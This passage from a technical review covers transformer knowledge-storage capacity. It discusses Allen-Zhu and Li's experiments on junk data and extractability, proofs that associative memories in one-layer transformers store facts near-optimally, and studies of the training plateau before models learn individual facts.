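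The gain from Canon layers also carried over. The 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers reached the final MMLU score of the one without them after about 28% fewer training tokens. In smaller runs of 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs had hidden this difference. Part 4.2 does not settle the question of gated MLPs, because all its transformers use them. MMLU tests reasoning as well as knowledge, so these scores cannot be converted into bits per parameter.

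### Useful facts among junk

Most web text contains little that anyone would want a model to remember. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful data, the biographies of a limited group of people, with junk that made up seven eighths of the training tokens. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people. In the runs for which they report a figure, each of these people appeared at most about 0.2 times on average, so the model had no real chance of learning about them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained eight times as long as before so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times.

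| Other text in training | Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| Random junk | 100 | 20 times lower |
| Random junk | 300 | 3 times lower |
| Random junk | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| Random junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| Biographies of the same 1,000 people, repeated | 100 | unchanged |
| Random junk, with a marker before useful text | 100 | 2 times lower |
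| Random junk, with a marker before useful text | 300 | unchanged |

Even after 1,000 exposures to the useful text, a model that also read random junk stored less than a model that had read only useful text 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the number of exposures fixed when they added junk, so a drop in exposures does not explain the loss. The amount of other text cannot be the only cause either, since an equal amount of repetitive text did no harm. A likely explanation is that the model soon predicts repetitive text almost perfectly, after which that text hardly changes the weights. Random junk never becomes predictable, so it keeps changing the weights to fit facts that will not come up again.

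The marker was a special token at the start of each piece of useful text. The model was not told what the token meant, but it evidently learned during training that the text after it was worth storing. At 100 exposures, the marker reduced the loss of capacity tenfold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. They recommend adding the domain name to all pre-training text, which takes little work, so that a model can learn for itself which sites have facts that recur.

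The factor of 20 is probably specific to this set-up. The junk biographies used the same templates as the useful ones, so without the marker only the names distinguished them. Real junk, such as product listings and spam, seldom resembles an encyclopedia, and a model may be able to tell the two apart without a marker. On the other hand, useful facts may make up much less than an eighth of web text. Allen-Zhu left junk out of the knowledge test for Part 4.1 because junk's effects can depend heavily on the format of rare examples. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, and it fits Yandex's experience that gains from rewritten pages shrank when a much larger corpus diluted those pages.

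### Whether the stored bits are usable

The capacity ratio measures how well a model predicts attributes inside biographies. The experiments on single biographies showed that a model can do this perfectly and still fail to answer questions, so Allen-Zhu and Li checked whether the 2 bits per parameter were extractable. They repeated the test from Part 3.1 on questions about the second half of the people. They tried nine combinations of ranks for the low-rank corrections and kept the best result for each model, which is fair because they wanted to know the most that could be extracted from it.

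The models answered questions almost as well as they completed biographies. Only those at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse, with fewer correct answers by a factor of about 1.2. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this factor is for exact answers, and that the loss in bits may be smaller, since a model that gets a date slightly wrong may still have most of the information.

This check used biographies that were reworded at every exposure. A model trained on only one biography per person also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but almost none of that knowledge could be extracted, so a high capacity ratio does not by itself mean that a model can use what it has stored. Every question gave the person's name, so the check does not cover reverse lookup.

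### How the bits are spread across layers

Allen-Zhu and Li say little about where in the model these bits are stored. They removed the last layer from models close to their capacity limit and used the query probe from Part 3.1 to measure how much knowledge remained. If each of L layers held an equal and separate share of the facts, removing one would leave a fraction 1 − 1/L of them, or about 92% in a 12-layer model. The probe often found much less. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the model to a safe with combination locks, which will not open if one number is missing.

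They left the detailed results out of the paper because they did not find them especially interesting, so it is hard to judge how general the pattern is. A linear probe may also miss some of what remains, as in Part 3.1. Still, one would expect tight packing in a model at its limit, which has no room for spare copies. A model with many more parameters than its facts require could store the same fact in several places, so removing a layer might do much less harm.

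## A proof that one transformer layer can store facts at near-optimal capacity

Part 3.3 measures how many facts a transformer can store but does not explain how its weights could hold so many. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) describes one way, motivated partly by the near-linear growth of capacity with model size that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. It proves that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in a synthetic recall task if its parameter count is proportional to the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors. The proof treats the weight matrices as associative memories.

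### A matrix as a memory

Suppose a matrix has to map each person to their birth city. Let e₁ be Anya's embedding and u₁ the embedding of Princeton, her birth city, each with d entries and length 1. The outer product u₁e₁ᵀ is the d by d matrix whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th entry of u₁ times the c-th entry of e₁. Multiplying this matrix by any vector v gives u₁(e₁·v), which is Princeton's embedding scaled by how closely v matches Anya's. If v is Anya's embedding, the dot product is 1 and the result is Princeton's embedding, while any v at right angles to Anya's embedding gives zero.

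To store N pairs in one matrix, one adds up their outer products:

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ.

Teuvo Kohonen described such memories in 1972, long before transformers, and *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) used them to interpret the layers of an image generator. If the input embeddings are all at right angles to one another, the matrix makes no errors. But a space with d dimensions can fit at most d such directions, so an error-free memory of this kind can hold only d pairs.

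Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, applied the idea to language models. They studied a two-layer transformer with random, fixed embeddings and described its weight matrices as weighted sums of outer products. They also showed that training leads to this form, because with fixed embeddings, every step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss adds a weighted sum of outer products to a weight matrix.

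Random embeddings are nearly orthogonal when d is large. The dot product of two of them is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.1 when d is 100. A matrix can therefore store more than d pairs if small errors are acceptable. Researchers call this superposition.

Whether small errors matter depends on how the model reads out its answer. In *Scaling laws for associative memories* (2024), Vivien Cabannes, Elvis Dohmatob and Alberto Bietti compared the matrix's output with the embedding of every possible answer and chose the answer with the highest score. The output doesn't have to equal Princeton's embedding as long as it matches Princeton better than any other city. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) uses the same rule, and a language model picks its most likely next token the same way. According to *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026), Cabannes and colleagues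 studied this model with a fixed number of possible answers, and Nichani and colleagues were the first to work out its capacity when the number of answers grows with the number of inputs.

### How much interference the memory can tolerate

Suppose there are N people, each with a different answer, and every embedding points in a random direction. When the input is person i, the score of answer j is

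u_j·(W e_i) = Σ_k (u_j·u_k)(e_k·e_i).

For the correct answer, j = i, the term with k = i is exactly 1. Each of the other N − 1 terms is the product of two dot products of size 1/√d, so it is about 1/d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. These terms partly cancel, and their sum is interference with a standard deviation of about √N/d. A wrong answer's score has no term equal to 1, only the same kind of interference plus two terms of size 1/√d that matter less as N grows.

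The correct answer therefore stands out when √N/d is well below 1, that is, when d² is well above N. The matrix has d² entries, so capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The numbers below are for 1,000 people and 1,000 possible answers.

| Embeddings | Entries in W | Typical interference | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, d = 100 | 10,000 | 0.32 | Fails for most people |
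| Random, d = 300 | 90,000 | 0.11 | Works for everyone |
| Orthogonal, d = 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | Exact |

The correct answer scores 1 on average, but it must outscore 999 wrong answers. When d is 100, interference of about 0.32 typically brings the highest wrong score to about 1.1, and the correct score also varies by about 0.32. If the interference follows a normal distribution, the correct answer scores highest for only about a third of the people.

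Nichani and colleagues show that the gap between the correct score and the score of one particular wrong answer has a variance of exactly 2/d + 1/d² + 2(N − 2)/d². For d = 300, the gap averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.17. A wrong answer scores higher than the correct one only if the gap falls almost six standard deviations below its average, which is unlikely to happen even once among the million or so combinations of a person and a wrong answer.

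Theorem 1 of Nichani and colleagues makes this argument rigorous. If every input has a different answer and d² is at least N times a power of log N, the sum of outer products recalls all N pairs with high probability. One step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces this sum. A similar result holds for a matrix of rank m, which has about 2md free parameters instead of d², if md is at least N times a power of log N. The low-rank result matters for transformers because the matrices in an attention head usually have low rank.

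The proof uses the fourth power of the logarithm, which is very conservative. For N = 1,000, log N is 6.9 and its fourth power is about 2,300. Even with its unspecified constant set to 1, the theorem would require d to be about 1,500, which is more than orthogonal embeddings need. The theorem describes how capacity grows with size and is not suited to choosing d for a particular memory.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, including Nichani and Lee, later found the exact factor in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026). They proved that, in the limit of large N and d, the plain sum of outer products works when d² is above 8N log N. The best possible matrix needs only 2N log N, and below this threshold no matrix recalls every pair. Giorlandino and colleagues independently found the same two thresholds by applying methods from statistical physics to a simplified version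 of the problem, in which each input has its own set of competing answers.

For N = 1,000, these formulas give d = 235 for the plain sum and d = 118 for the best matrix. The 118 is probably too high, because convergence to the limit is slow. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction, d² ≈ N(2 log N − 3 log log N), which fits their simulations and gives d ≈ 90 for the best matrix. So a better matrix may succeed at d = 100, even though the plain sum fails there.

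The best matrix can store more facts for its size because it makes the scores of correct answers more even. With the plain sum, some people's correct answers score far above all the wrong answers, while others score below a wrong answer. In the simulations of Giorlandino and colleagues, the best matrix raises nearly every correct score to just above the highest score that a wrong answer is likely to reach. Barnfield and colleagues use a similar idea in their proof. They use most of the dimensions for a plain sum, find the few inputs whose correct answers don't outscore the wrong ones by a large enough margin, and use the remaining dimensions to raise the scores of those correct answers.

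### Why shared answers call for an MLP

Biographies don't fit the assumption that everyone has a different answer. In bioS, about 500 of the 100,000 people were born in Princeton. For a person born elsewhere, Princeton's score includes one term for each of those 500 people, and each term is about 1/√d instead of 1/d because all 500 share the same output embedding. With 768-dimensional embeddings, the interference from these terms alone has a standard deviation of about √(500/768), or 0.8, so the plain sum would get many birth cities wrong. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a linear memory can fall to about d when inputs share answers.

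A matrix also can't combine two inputs into something new. Bietti and colleagues point out that when the input is the sum of two embeddings, the output is the sum of the matrix's outputs for each. "Anya" plus "birth city" would give what the matrix stores for Anya plus what it stores for birth city.

An MLP can overcome both problems because it applies a nonlinear function between its two matrices. Theorem 2 of Nichani and colleagues covers an MLP with m neurons, which computes Vᵀσ(We) from an input embedding e and has 2md parameters. This MLP can recall N associations, whether or not they share answers, if md is at least N times a power of log N.

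In outline, the construction gives each neuron random input weights w and sets its output weights so that, averaged over many neurons, the MLP computes

F(e_i) ≈ Σ_k u_k (e_k·e_i)^p,

where u_k is now the embedding of input k's answer, which other inputs may share. A linear memory has the same formula with p = 1. Raising the dot products to a higher power leaves the match at 1 but shrinks everything else. When d is 100, the dot product of two different embeddings is about 0.1, and its cube is about 0.001. Interference between embeddings soon becomes negligible.

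The MLP's capacity is still limited, because a finite number of neurons only approximates the average. The variance of the error is proportional to N/(md), so the number of neurons has to grow with the number of associations. The full proof is more complicated. It stores the associations in small adjustments to the first layer's weights, and it assumes that σ is a polynomial instead of ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

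Nichani and colleagues then trained both kinds of memory and searched for the largest N at which each could reach 99% accuracy. When each input had its own answer, N log N grew in proportion to d² for a matrix and to md for an MLP with the ReLU function. When there were only 32 possible answers, N itself grew in proportion to md for the MLP. This fits the amount of information each association requires, since choosing among N answers takes log₂ N bits, which grows with N, while choosing among 32 always takes 5 bits.

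### A recall task with distractions

A transformer also has to find the relevant words in its prompt. Nichani and colleagues designed a task that requires both finding those words and recalling the fact they refer to. It has S subjects, R relations and a fixed answer for every subject-relation pair, so there are S × R facts. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation at random positions. The last position always holds an end marker, from which the model has to predict the answer, and random noise tokens fill the remaining positions. For example, if the prompt contains "Anya" and "birth city" among the noise, the model should predict "Princeton".

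Every subject, relation and answer is a single token. No answer belongs to more than one relation, and D is the largest number of possible answers to any relation. The model has one attention layer with H heads, which each work in d_h dimensions and together have 4Hdd_h parameters. An MLP with 2md parameters may follow. The embeddings are random and don't count towards the parameter total.

Nichani and colleagues prove that such a model can reach 100% accuracy by storing the facts either in attention, with no MLP (Theorem 3), or in the MLP (Theorem 4). With high probability over the choice of embeddings, suitable weights exist if the model meets the conditions below, which omit logarithmic factors.

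| Quantity | Facts in attention (Theorem 3) | Facts in the MLP (Theorem 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding length d | At least R and at least D | Can be much smaller than S and R |
| Total head dimensions Hd_h | At least S + R | At least S + R |
| MLP width m | No MLP | At least the number of facts that share the commonest answer |
| MLP size md | No MLP | At least S × R |

If only some combinations of subject and relation have answers to store, the storage requirement falls to the number of those facts.

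### Attention as filter and store

In both constructions, attention first filters out the noise. Each head handles a group of subjects or a group of relations. Its key and query matrices contain a sum of outer products that links each token in the group to the end marker. At the end of the prompt, the head therefore gives a high attention score to any token in its group and a low score to noise. Scaling up these scores makes the head attend almost entirely to one token. If the prompt contains no token from its group, the head attends to the end marker instead, and its other matrices map that to zero. For Anya's birth city, one head attends to "Anya", another attends to "birth city", and the rest output zero.

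In Theorem 3, the value and output matrices of each head also store the facts. For Anya, they return the sum of the embeddings of all her answers, including Princeton, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Communications and Meta Platforms. For "birth city", they return the sum of the embeddings of every possible birth city. The model adds the two results. Princeton, her birth city, is in both sums and scores about 2. Anya's other answers and the other birth cities are each in only one sum and score about 1, and everything else scores about 0. The proof shows that interference changes each head's contribution by at most 1/5, so the correct answer scores at least 8/5 and every other answer at most 7/5.

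The size conditions follow from these steps. The model has to hold R answers in superposition for each subject and up to D for each relation, so d must be at least as large as R and D, up to logarithmic factors. Each head can handle about d_h tokens, so the heads together need about S + R dimensions. The example shows why different relations can't share answers. If Menlo Park were a possible birth city as well as the location of Anya's employer, it would appear in both sums and tie with Princeton.

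In this construction, Anya's name contributes a vector that holds all of her answers in superposition, which would let a probe read every attribute right after her name. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes found something similar in models trained on varied biographies, but this doesn't show that the trained models use the same matrices.

### Attention as filter, MLP as store

In Theorem 4, attention only finds the two tokens and passes them on. It puts the subject's embedding in one half of the dimensions and the relation's in the other, so the MLP receives the sum of the two without mixing them up. The MLP then works like the one in Theorem 2, except that the strength of each stored fact depends on the product

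(s·s′)^p (r·r′)^q,

where s and r are the subject and relation in the prompt and s′ and r′ are those of the stored fact. The product is large only if both match. When the prompt asks for Anya's birth city, the fact about her university has a matching subject but the wrong relation, so its contribution is close to zero. The same is true of someone else's birth city.

Since the product picks out a single fact, the model doesn't need to compare overlapping lists, and d can be much smaller than the number of answers. But the MLP has to be wide enough to handle the most common answer. If 500 people were born in Princeton, their facts all push the output towards the same embedding, and errors in their contributions add up in Princeton's score. More neurons make those errors smaller.

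In Theorem 4, attention brings the name and the relation together before the MLP looks up the answer. A one-layer transformer has to work in this order because its only MLP comes after its only attention layer. Large models seem to use a different order, with MLPs often adding information at the name before attention moves it. Theorem 4 is evidence that an MLP can store facts efficiently, but it does not describe how a 32-layer model recalls them.

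### Trading attention for MLP parameters

Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on the task to see whether real capacity follows the theorems. They used prompts of 32 tokens, equal numbers of subjects and relations, and eight possible answers per relation. For each model, they searched for the largest set of facts it could learn with at least 99% accuracy, using the best of three learning rates. They repeated this for models with different proportions of attention and MLP parameters. In every case, the number of facts grew in proportion to the total number of parameters.

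The same trend appeared when the number of heads changed, when every subject had a different answer for each relation, or when the number of subjects was the square of the number of relations. The theorems guarantee recall if either attention or the MLP is large enough by itself. The experiments suggest that a trained model can also divide the facts between the two.

A second experiment fixed the data at 32 subjects, 32 relations and eight answers per relation, or 1,024 facts, and varied the sizes of the attention and the MLP separately. Models with fewer parameters in one part could still reach almost perfect accuracy if they had more in the other. But no MLP was large enough to make up for very few attention parameters. This fits the requirement that attention separate subjects and relations from noise.

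These tests measure accuracy, not what the weights contain, so a model could match the predicted scaling while using a different mechanism. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models build memories of this kind.

### Why the capacity is near-optimal

To show that no other design could do much better, Nichani and colleagues derive lower bounds on the information a model needs. In Theorem 7, a learner sees a list of N random answers, each drawn from M equally likely possibilities, and has to summarise it in B bits. It then answers questions using only those bits. Each answer contains log₂ M bits of information, so the learner can store at most about B/log₂ M answers in full. The theorem states that its average loss is at least

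log M × (the share of questions about inputs beyond the B/log₂ M most common ones).

Recalling 1,000 associations, each with 1,000 possible answers, therefore takes about 10,000 bits. If only 5,000 bits were available and all questions were equally common, the loss would be at least about half that of guessing.

If some inputs are much more common than others, the best strategy is to store the most common ones first. When the frequency of the x-th most common input is proportional to x^(−α), with α above 1, the bound on the loss falls in proportion to B^(1−α), where B is the number of bits. With α = 2, for example, doubling B halves the bound. An MLP memory that stores the most common associations achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

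Theorem 8 extends the argument to the recall task. The learner also has to find out which D answers, out of a vocabulary of V tokens, belong to each relation. If V is at least 2RD and there are enough subjects compared with possible answers, zero loss requires

B ≥ SR log₂ D + (1 − c)RD log₂(V/D),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of recording the right answer for every subject and relation, and the second is the cost of learning each relation's possible answers. Part 3.3's bound has corresponding terms for attribute values and for the lists they come from, and Nichani and colleagues acknowledge the similarity.

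These bounds are in bits, whereas the constructions count parameters. The difference could matter a great deal, because a single weight with enough decimal places can hold any amount of data. Other researchers have shown that a network can memorise N labels with only about √N parameters if each parameter has about √N bits. Nichani and colleagues show that the linear memory doesn't rely on such precise weights. They round the weights and prove that about log₂(16Nd) bits per weight are enough, which is 22 bits for N = 1,000 and d = 300. This is only an upper bound on the precision the memory needs, so it can't explain the effects of rounding that Allen-Zhu and Li found in trained models.

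### Comparison with the biography models

The theorems reproduce the main finding of Part 3.3, that the number of facts a transformer can store grows in proportion to its size. They do not explain why the ratio is 2 bits per parameter, because they hold only up to logarithmic factors and unspecified constants. These can be ignored when describing growth, but they could change a predicted ratio by a factor of ten or a thousand.

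The exact thresholds for a single matrix allow a comparison with trained transformers. Storing N associations among N answers takes about N log₂ N bits. With random embeddings, the best matrix needs 2N ln N entries to do this, so it holds 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, bits per entry. The plain sum of outer products holds about 0.18. At 2 bits per parameter, a trained transformer stores almost three times as much as the best matrix and eleven times as much as the plain sum.

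This comparison is rough. The matrix's embeddings are random and don't count as parameters, while Allen-Zhu and Li train the embeddings and count those of every token that appears in the data. Allen-Zhu and Li also give credit for partial knowledge, but the thresholds require the correct answer to rank first for every input. Barnfield and colleagues show that if N grows in proportion to d², perfect recall is impossible, but the correct answer can still rank near the top. Training the embeddings and using nonlinear layers might account for the rest of the gap, but none of these papers tests this.

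Theorem 3 proves that attention can store facts by itself, as it did in the models without MLPs in Part 3.3. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) supports this with experiments in which the accuracy of trained models without MLPs grew linearly with the number of attention heads. But Theorem 3 does not explain why attention stored the biographies so efficiently.

The construction's parameter count is near-optimal only if there are at least as many relations as possible answers to each (R ≥ D). BioS has six relations and, even without birth dates, up to 300 possible answers per relation. With 100,000 people, S × D is 30 million, so the construction would need at least 30 million attention parameters before logarithmic factors. At 2 bits per parameter, about 2.9 million parameters are enough to store the whole data set.

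Storing the facts in the MLP doesn't avoid the problem, because attention still needs S + R head dimensions to filter the prompt. In a standard transformer, the heads together have d dimensions. For the main biography model, d is 768, while S is 100,000. Even with 256-dimensional embeddings, the filter alone would need about 100 million parameters.

Much of this overhead comes from treating each person as a separate token. The names in bioS are combinations of 1,800 first, middle and last names, so a trained model doesn't need a separate filter entry for every person. But it must combine the parts of a name before it can look anything up, and the one-layer constructions have no step for this. They suit a table with about as many relations as subjects much better than one like bioS, which has far more subjects than relations. The capacity of the trained one-layer models still grew linearly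 when subjects far outnumbered relations, although the theorems require a more balanced table.

The theorems also don't cover how quickly a model learns, so they don't explain why models without MLPs stored less after only 100 exposures. Theorems 3 and 4 prove only that suitable weights exist. Nichani and colleagues analyse training separately, in a simpler model.

The most important finding that the theorems do not cover is the difference between memorisation and extraction. In the recall task, training and test prompts both consist of a subject, a relation, noise and an end marker, so a model that has learned the training prompts has already learned to answer the test questions. The noise is random and changes from prompt to prompt, so only the subject and the relation help to predict the answer. The task therefore corresponds to the biographies with five shuffled wordings. It has no equivalent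 of the single fixed biography, where the model could predict an employer from earlier sentences instead of the name.

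## How training builds recall in one-layer models

Training might never reach the weights that the storage constructions describe, so Nichani and colleagues also analyse training in a simpler version of the model. They prove that this simpler model eventually learns every fact. Before that, it goes through a stage in which its answers depend on the relation but not the subject. Larger transformers trained on biographies go through a similar stage.

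### The relation before the subject

The simplified model has one attention layer and no MLP. All its embeddings are orthogonal, so stored facts don't interfere with one another. Its attention is linear, which means that it skips the step that converts attention scores into proportions. The score of an answer a is then a sum over the tokens z in the prompt:

score(a) = Σ_z k(z) v(a, z).

Here k(z) measures how strongly the end marker attends to the token z, and v(a, z) measures how much z favours the answer a. To give Anya's birth city, the model needs high values of k for "Anya" and "birth city", and values of v that make both tokens favour Princeton.

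Nichani and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and unlimited data. Every v(a, z) starts at the same small positive number δ, and every k(z) starts somewhat higher. Since the score depends only on products of k and v, gradient flow never changes the difference k(z)² − Σ_a v(a, z)², which equals δ² at the start. So k(z) never falls to zero, where training on token z could stall. By Theorem 5, the loss eventually falls below any positive number.

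Theorem 6 describes an intermediate stage of training. Here S is the number of subjects, R the number of relations and D the largest number of answers to any relation. The theorem assumes that all S × R facts are equally common, that S is at least 8R√(2D), and that there are many different noise tokens. If δ is small enough, there is a time when the model's prediction for any prompt is close to the overall distribution of answers for its relation, while all the weights for subjects and noise tokens are still below √δ.

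In one run, Nichani and colleagues used 16 subjects and 4 relations with 8 answers each, making 64 facts. The loss fell in two steps.

| Stage | Answers the model considers likely | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All 32, about equally | ln 32 ≈ 3.47 |
| Plateau | The 8 that fit the relation | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 |
| End | The correct one | 0 |

The model learns to use the relation first because each relation appears in a quarter of the prompts, while each subject appears in only a sixteenth. When all weights are small, a token's weights grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on how common the token is and how far it narrows down the answer. If each relation's answers are equally common, the rate is √((1 − 1/R)/D)/R for a relation and √((1 − 1/D)/R)/S for a subject. In this run, the rates are 0.077 and 0.029, so a subject's weights grow only about fourteenfold in the time a relation's weights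 grow a thousandfold.

This calculation also suggests why the plateau appeared even though the run had fewer than the 128 subjects that the theorem's condition requires. The bioS biographies do meet the condition. With six relations and 67,200 possible birth dates, it requires about 17,600 people, and bioS has 100,000.

Nichani and colleagues call the middle stage hallucination. When prompted for the capital of France, a model at this stage names the capital of a random country, which is plausible but usually wrong. The label is a little harsh. The model spreads its probability over all the capitals, which is the best it can do without using the word "France", so it is not overconfident.

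A single head with ordinary softmax attention and random embeddings also went through this stage. It learned to put almost all its probability on answers that fit the relation while its total loss was still high. The stage therefore does not require linear attention or orthogonal embeddings.

### The same plateau in larger transformers

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues tracked recall in an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters. In their version of the biographies, the name and the attribute always come before the value, and the program writes a new biography each time a person comes up. Each attribute has 25 templates. For each person, the program uses 20 of them in training and keeps five for testing, so at test time the model has to predict Anya's employer in a sentence it has never seen about her.

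Zucchet and colleagues compare the loss on attribute values with a "no knowledge" baseline, the loss of a model that predicts values from their overall frequencies without any information about individuals. This baseline corresponds to ln 8 in the small run. The transformer's loss reached the baseline quickly and stayed there for a long time before the model began to learn about individual people. The pattern was the same with other learning rates and batch sizes, with models of up to 400 million parameters, and with a recurrent network in place of attention. They note that it agrees with the theory.

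The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so the model left the plateau after roughly the same number of biographies per person, however many people there were. The linear model behaves similarly, because the growth rate of a subject's weights is inversely proportional to S. The plateau may be part of the reason Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only half as much after 100 exposures as after 1,000, since a plateau that lasts for a fixed number of exposures takes up a larger share of a short run.

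Attention also develops in the same order in Theorem 6 and in the trained transformer. In the theorem, attention to the relation grows first, while attention to the subject stays close to zero. Early in training, the transformer paid little attention to the name when predicting an attribute and more to the surrounding words, which identify the attribute. Its attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau.

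### What ends the plateau

The experiments that gave new models the attention patterns of partly trained ones indicate that attention causes the delay. The new models had no plateau when given patterns recorded after the plateau. They learned more slowly with patterns recorded after 500 or 1,000 steps than with those of an untrained model.

Zucchet and colleagues explain this by how corrections travel through the network. When the model gets Anya's employer wrong, training adjusts the computations that contributed to the prediction. If attention at that point is mostly on "currently works for", most of the correction goes to the processing of those words, and little reaches the position of Anya's name, where the MLPs could store the fact. Once attention shifts to the name, more of the correction reaches that position.

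They also consider a statistical explanation, that the model needs several biographies of the same person to learn that the values are specific to that person. The near-proportional growth of the plateau supports this. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a model with borrowed attention patterns is trained on the same biographies and has no plateau.

Here the linear model is too simple. It has a separate k for every subject, so learning to attend to "Anya" doesn't help it attend to "Carlos". The transformer apparently learns to attend to names in general, including those of people it has seen only a few times.

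### Uneven data

If attention to names carries over from one person to another, the model could learn it quickly from a few people who appear often. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues made the i-th person appear with a frequency proportional to i^(−α). At α = 0 everyone is equally common, and at α = 1 the second person appears half as often as the first and the third a third as often.

In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. Higher values lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the few most common people. After the plateau, uneven data also slows learning about the people the model rarely sees. The best α was therefore higher for larger populations and for shorter training, where the plateau takes up more of the run.

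Changing the distribution during training avoids much of this drawback. The researchers trained a model on a subset of the people first and then on everyone equally, and it ended up with more knowledge than a model trained on the best power-law distribution. The advantage was greatest with large populations. They repeated the basic plateau result with five random seeds, but most of the other experiments used one seed each.

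These results partly explain why adding celebrities helped a model answer questions about people with only one biography each. The celebrities may teach the model to attend to names, where it then stores everyone's facts. Zucchet and colleagues' experiments show that people who appear often speed up learning, but they don't show that such people keep a model from relying on the shortcut of predicting one attribute from the others. Their models had little opportunity to learn that shortcut because the program never repeats a biography.

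Zucchet and colleagues also use the word "hallucination", but for nearly the opposite condition. During the plateau, their models' predictions about people who were not in the training data were as good as possible. The models started to become overconfident about these people when the plateau ended, just as they began to learn real facts. Zucchet and colleagues argue that this overconfidence makes it harder to add new people later by fine-tuning.

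The linear model does not explain this overconfidence. Training never changes the weights of a subject that is absent from the data, and the subject's embedding is orthogonal to those of the other subjects, so the model should predict from the relation alone. Real names, however, share first names and surnames, so an unfamiliar name may partly match names in the training data.

### Random embeddings and a limited number of examples

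The gradient-flow theorems assume unlimited data and as many dimensions as tokens, so they leave out superposition. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) keeps the random embeddings and counts how many training examples the model needs.

In their task, a prompt consists of L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V. One of them, at a random position, is informative, and the model must output that token's partner. Each token has its own partner, so there are V facts to learn. The token "Anya" can be informative in one prompt and noise in the next. The informative token is marked by a fixed "trigger" vector, which is added to its embedding when the model computes attention scores.

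The model trains on N examples for three gradient steps. At the start, attention is spread evenly over the prompt, and the value matrix, which will store the facts, is zero. The first step adds outer products that link each correct answer to the average of the tokens in its prompt. The irrelevant tokens vary from prompt to prompt, but the informative one is always there, so the correct associations are slightly stronger than the rest. The second step uses this difference to change the key and query weights so that attention shifts to the informative token. The third step can then store the facts with little interference from the irrelevant tokens.

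Success depends on the second step, because once attention finds the marked token, what remains is an easy classification problem. Theorem 1 of Vural and colleagues states that accuracy approaches 100% as V grows if, up to logarithmic factors,

1/(VL²) ≳ 1/(N√L · d · min(d, L)) + 1/(N√(Vd) · min(d, L)) + 1/(Nd√m).

The left side is the signal that directs attention to the trigger, and the right side is the sum of three kinds of error. The sign ≳ means "at least, ignoring logarithmic factors".

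| Term | Name | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(VL²) | Signal | Each fact appears in about 1/V of the examples, and even attention dilutes it by a factor of L in each of the first two steps |
| 1/(N√L · d · min(d, L)) | Gradient noise | Chance pairings of answers with irrelevant tokens |
| 1/(N√(Vd) · min(d, L)) | Mean bias | The average token is not zero, so all prompts have a component in common |
| 1/(Nd√m) | MLP noise | The random input weights of an MLP with m neurons (absent in a model without an MLP) |

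All three errors shrink as N or d grows, so more examples can make up for fewer dimensions. Longer prompts weaken the signal faster than they reduce any of the errors.

For prompts with L below d, keeping gradient noise below the signal requires Nd ≳ V√L. This condition already holds, because the theorem assumes that N is at least about V log V, enough for every fact to appear, and d is larger than √L. When L is above d, the requirement becomes Nd² ≳ VL^(3/2), which can fail.

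In the model without an MLP, the mean bias is what limits learning. The full requirement is

d² ≳ max(V, V^(2/3) L^(8/3) / N^(4/3)).

The first quantity is the space needed to store V facts, and the second is what is needed to learn them through training. The examples below use V = 10,000 and ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

| Prompt length L | Examples N | d needed for storage | d needed for training | Entries in the value matrix |
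|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 22 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 464 | about 215,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

With prompts of 100 tokens, the model needs only enough parameters to store the facts, but with prompts of 1,000 tokens, it needs about 20 times as many parameters or ten times as many examples. The extra examples repeat the same facts in more prompts, so that the effects of the irrelevant tokens can average out.

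A wide MLP allows smaller embeddings, as it does in the storage constructions, but it adds the MLP noise. If m grows as d² and N is close to its minimum, the number of MLP parameters must grow at least as fast as L³. This is more than storage requires once prompts are longer than about the cube root of V. Widening the MLP beyond this allows a smaller d but increases the total number of parameters.

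### How much of the trade-off is unavoidable

Vural and colleagues also prove a lower bound, for methods that use each prompt only through what even attention reveals about it. Such a method sees noisy versions of the average embedding of the prompt's tokens and the outer product of this average with itself. The formal proof also covers the average of the tokens' own outer products. Averaging L tokens in d dimensions hides most of the information about any one of them. The proof implies that these methods fail unless N is at least about V · max(1, L/d²), apart from logarithmic factors. (The informal version of the theorem has a minimum in place of the maximum, which does not match the formal one.)

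Vural and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is partly inherent in the data, but the bound gives this only limited support. When d² is larger than L, the bound implies only that the examples must cover nearly all the facts. In the model without an MLP, d² is always larger than L, because storage needs d² ≳ V and prompts are shorter than V. The bound implies more only for models with an MLP, small embeddings and long prompts. It also does not apply once attention starts to move away from its initial uniform weights.

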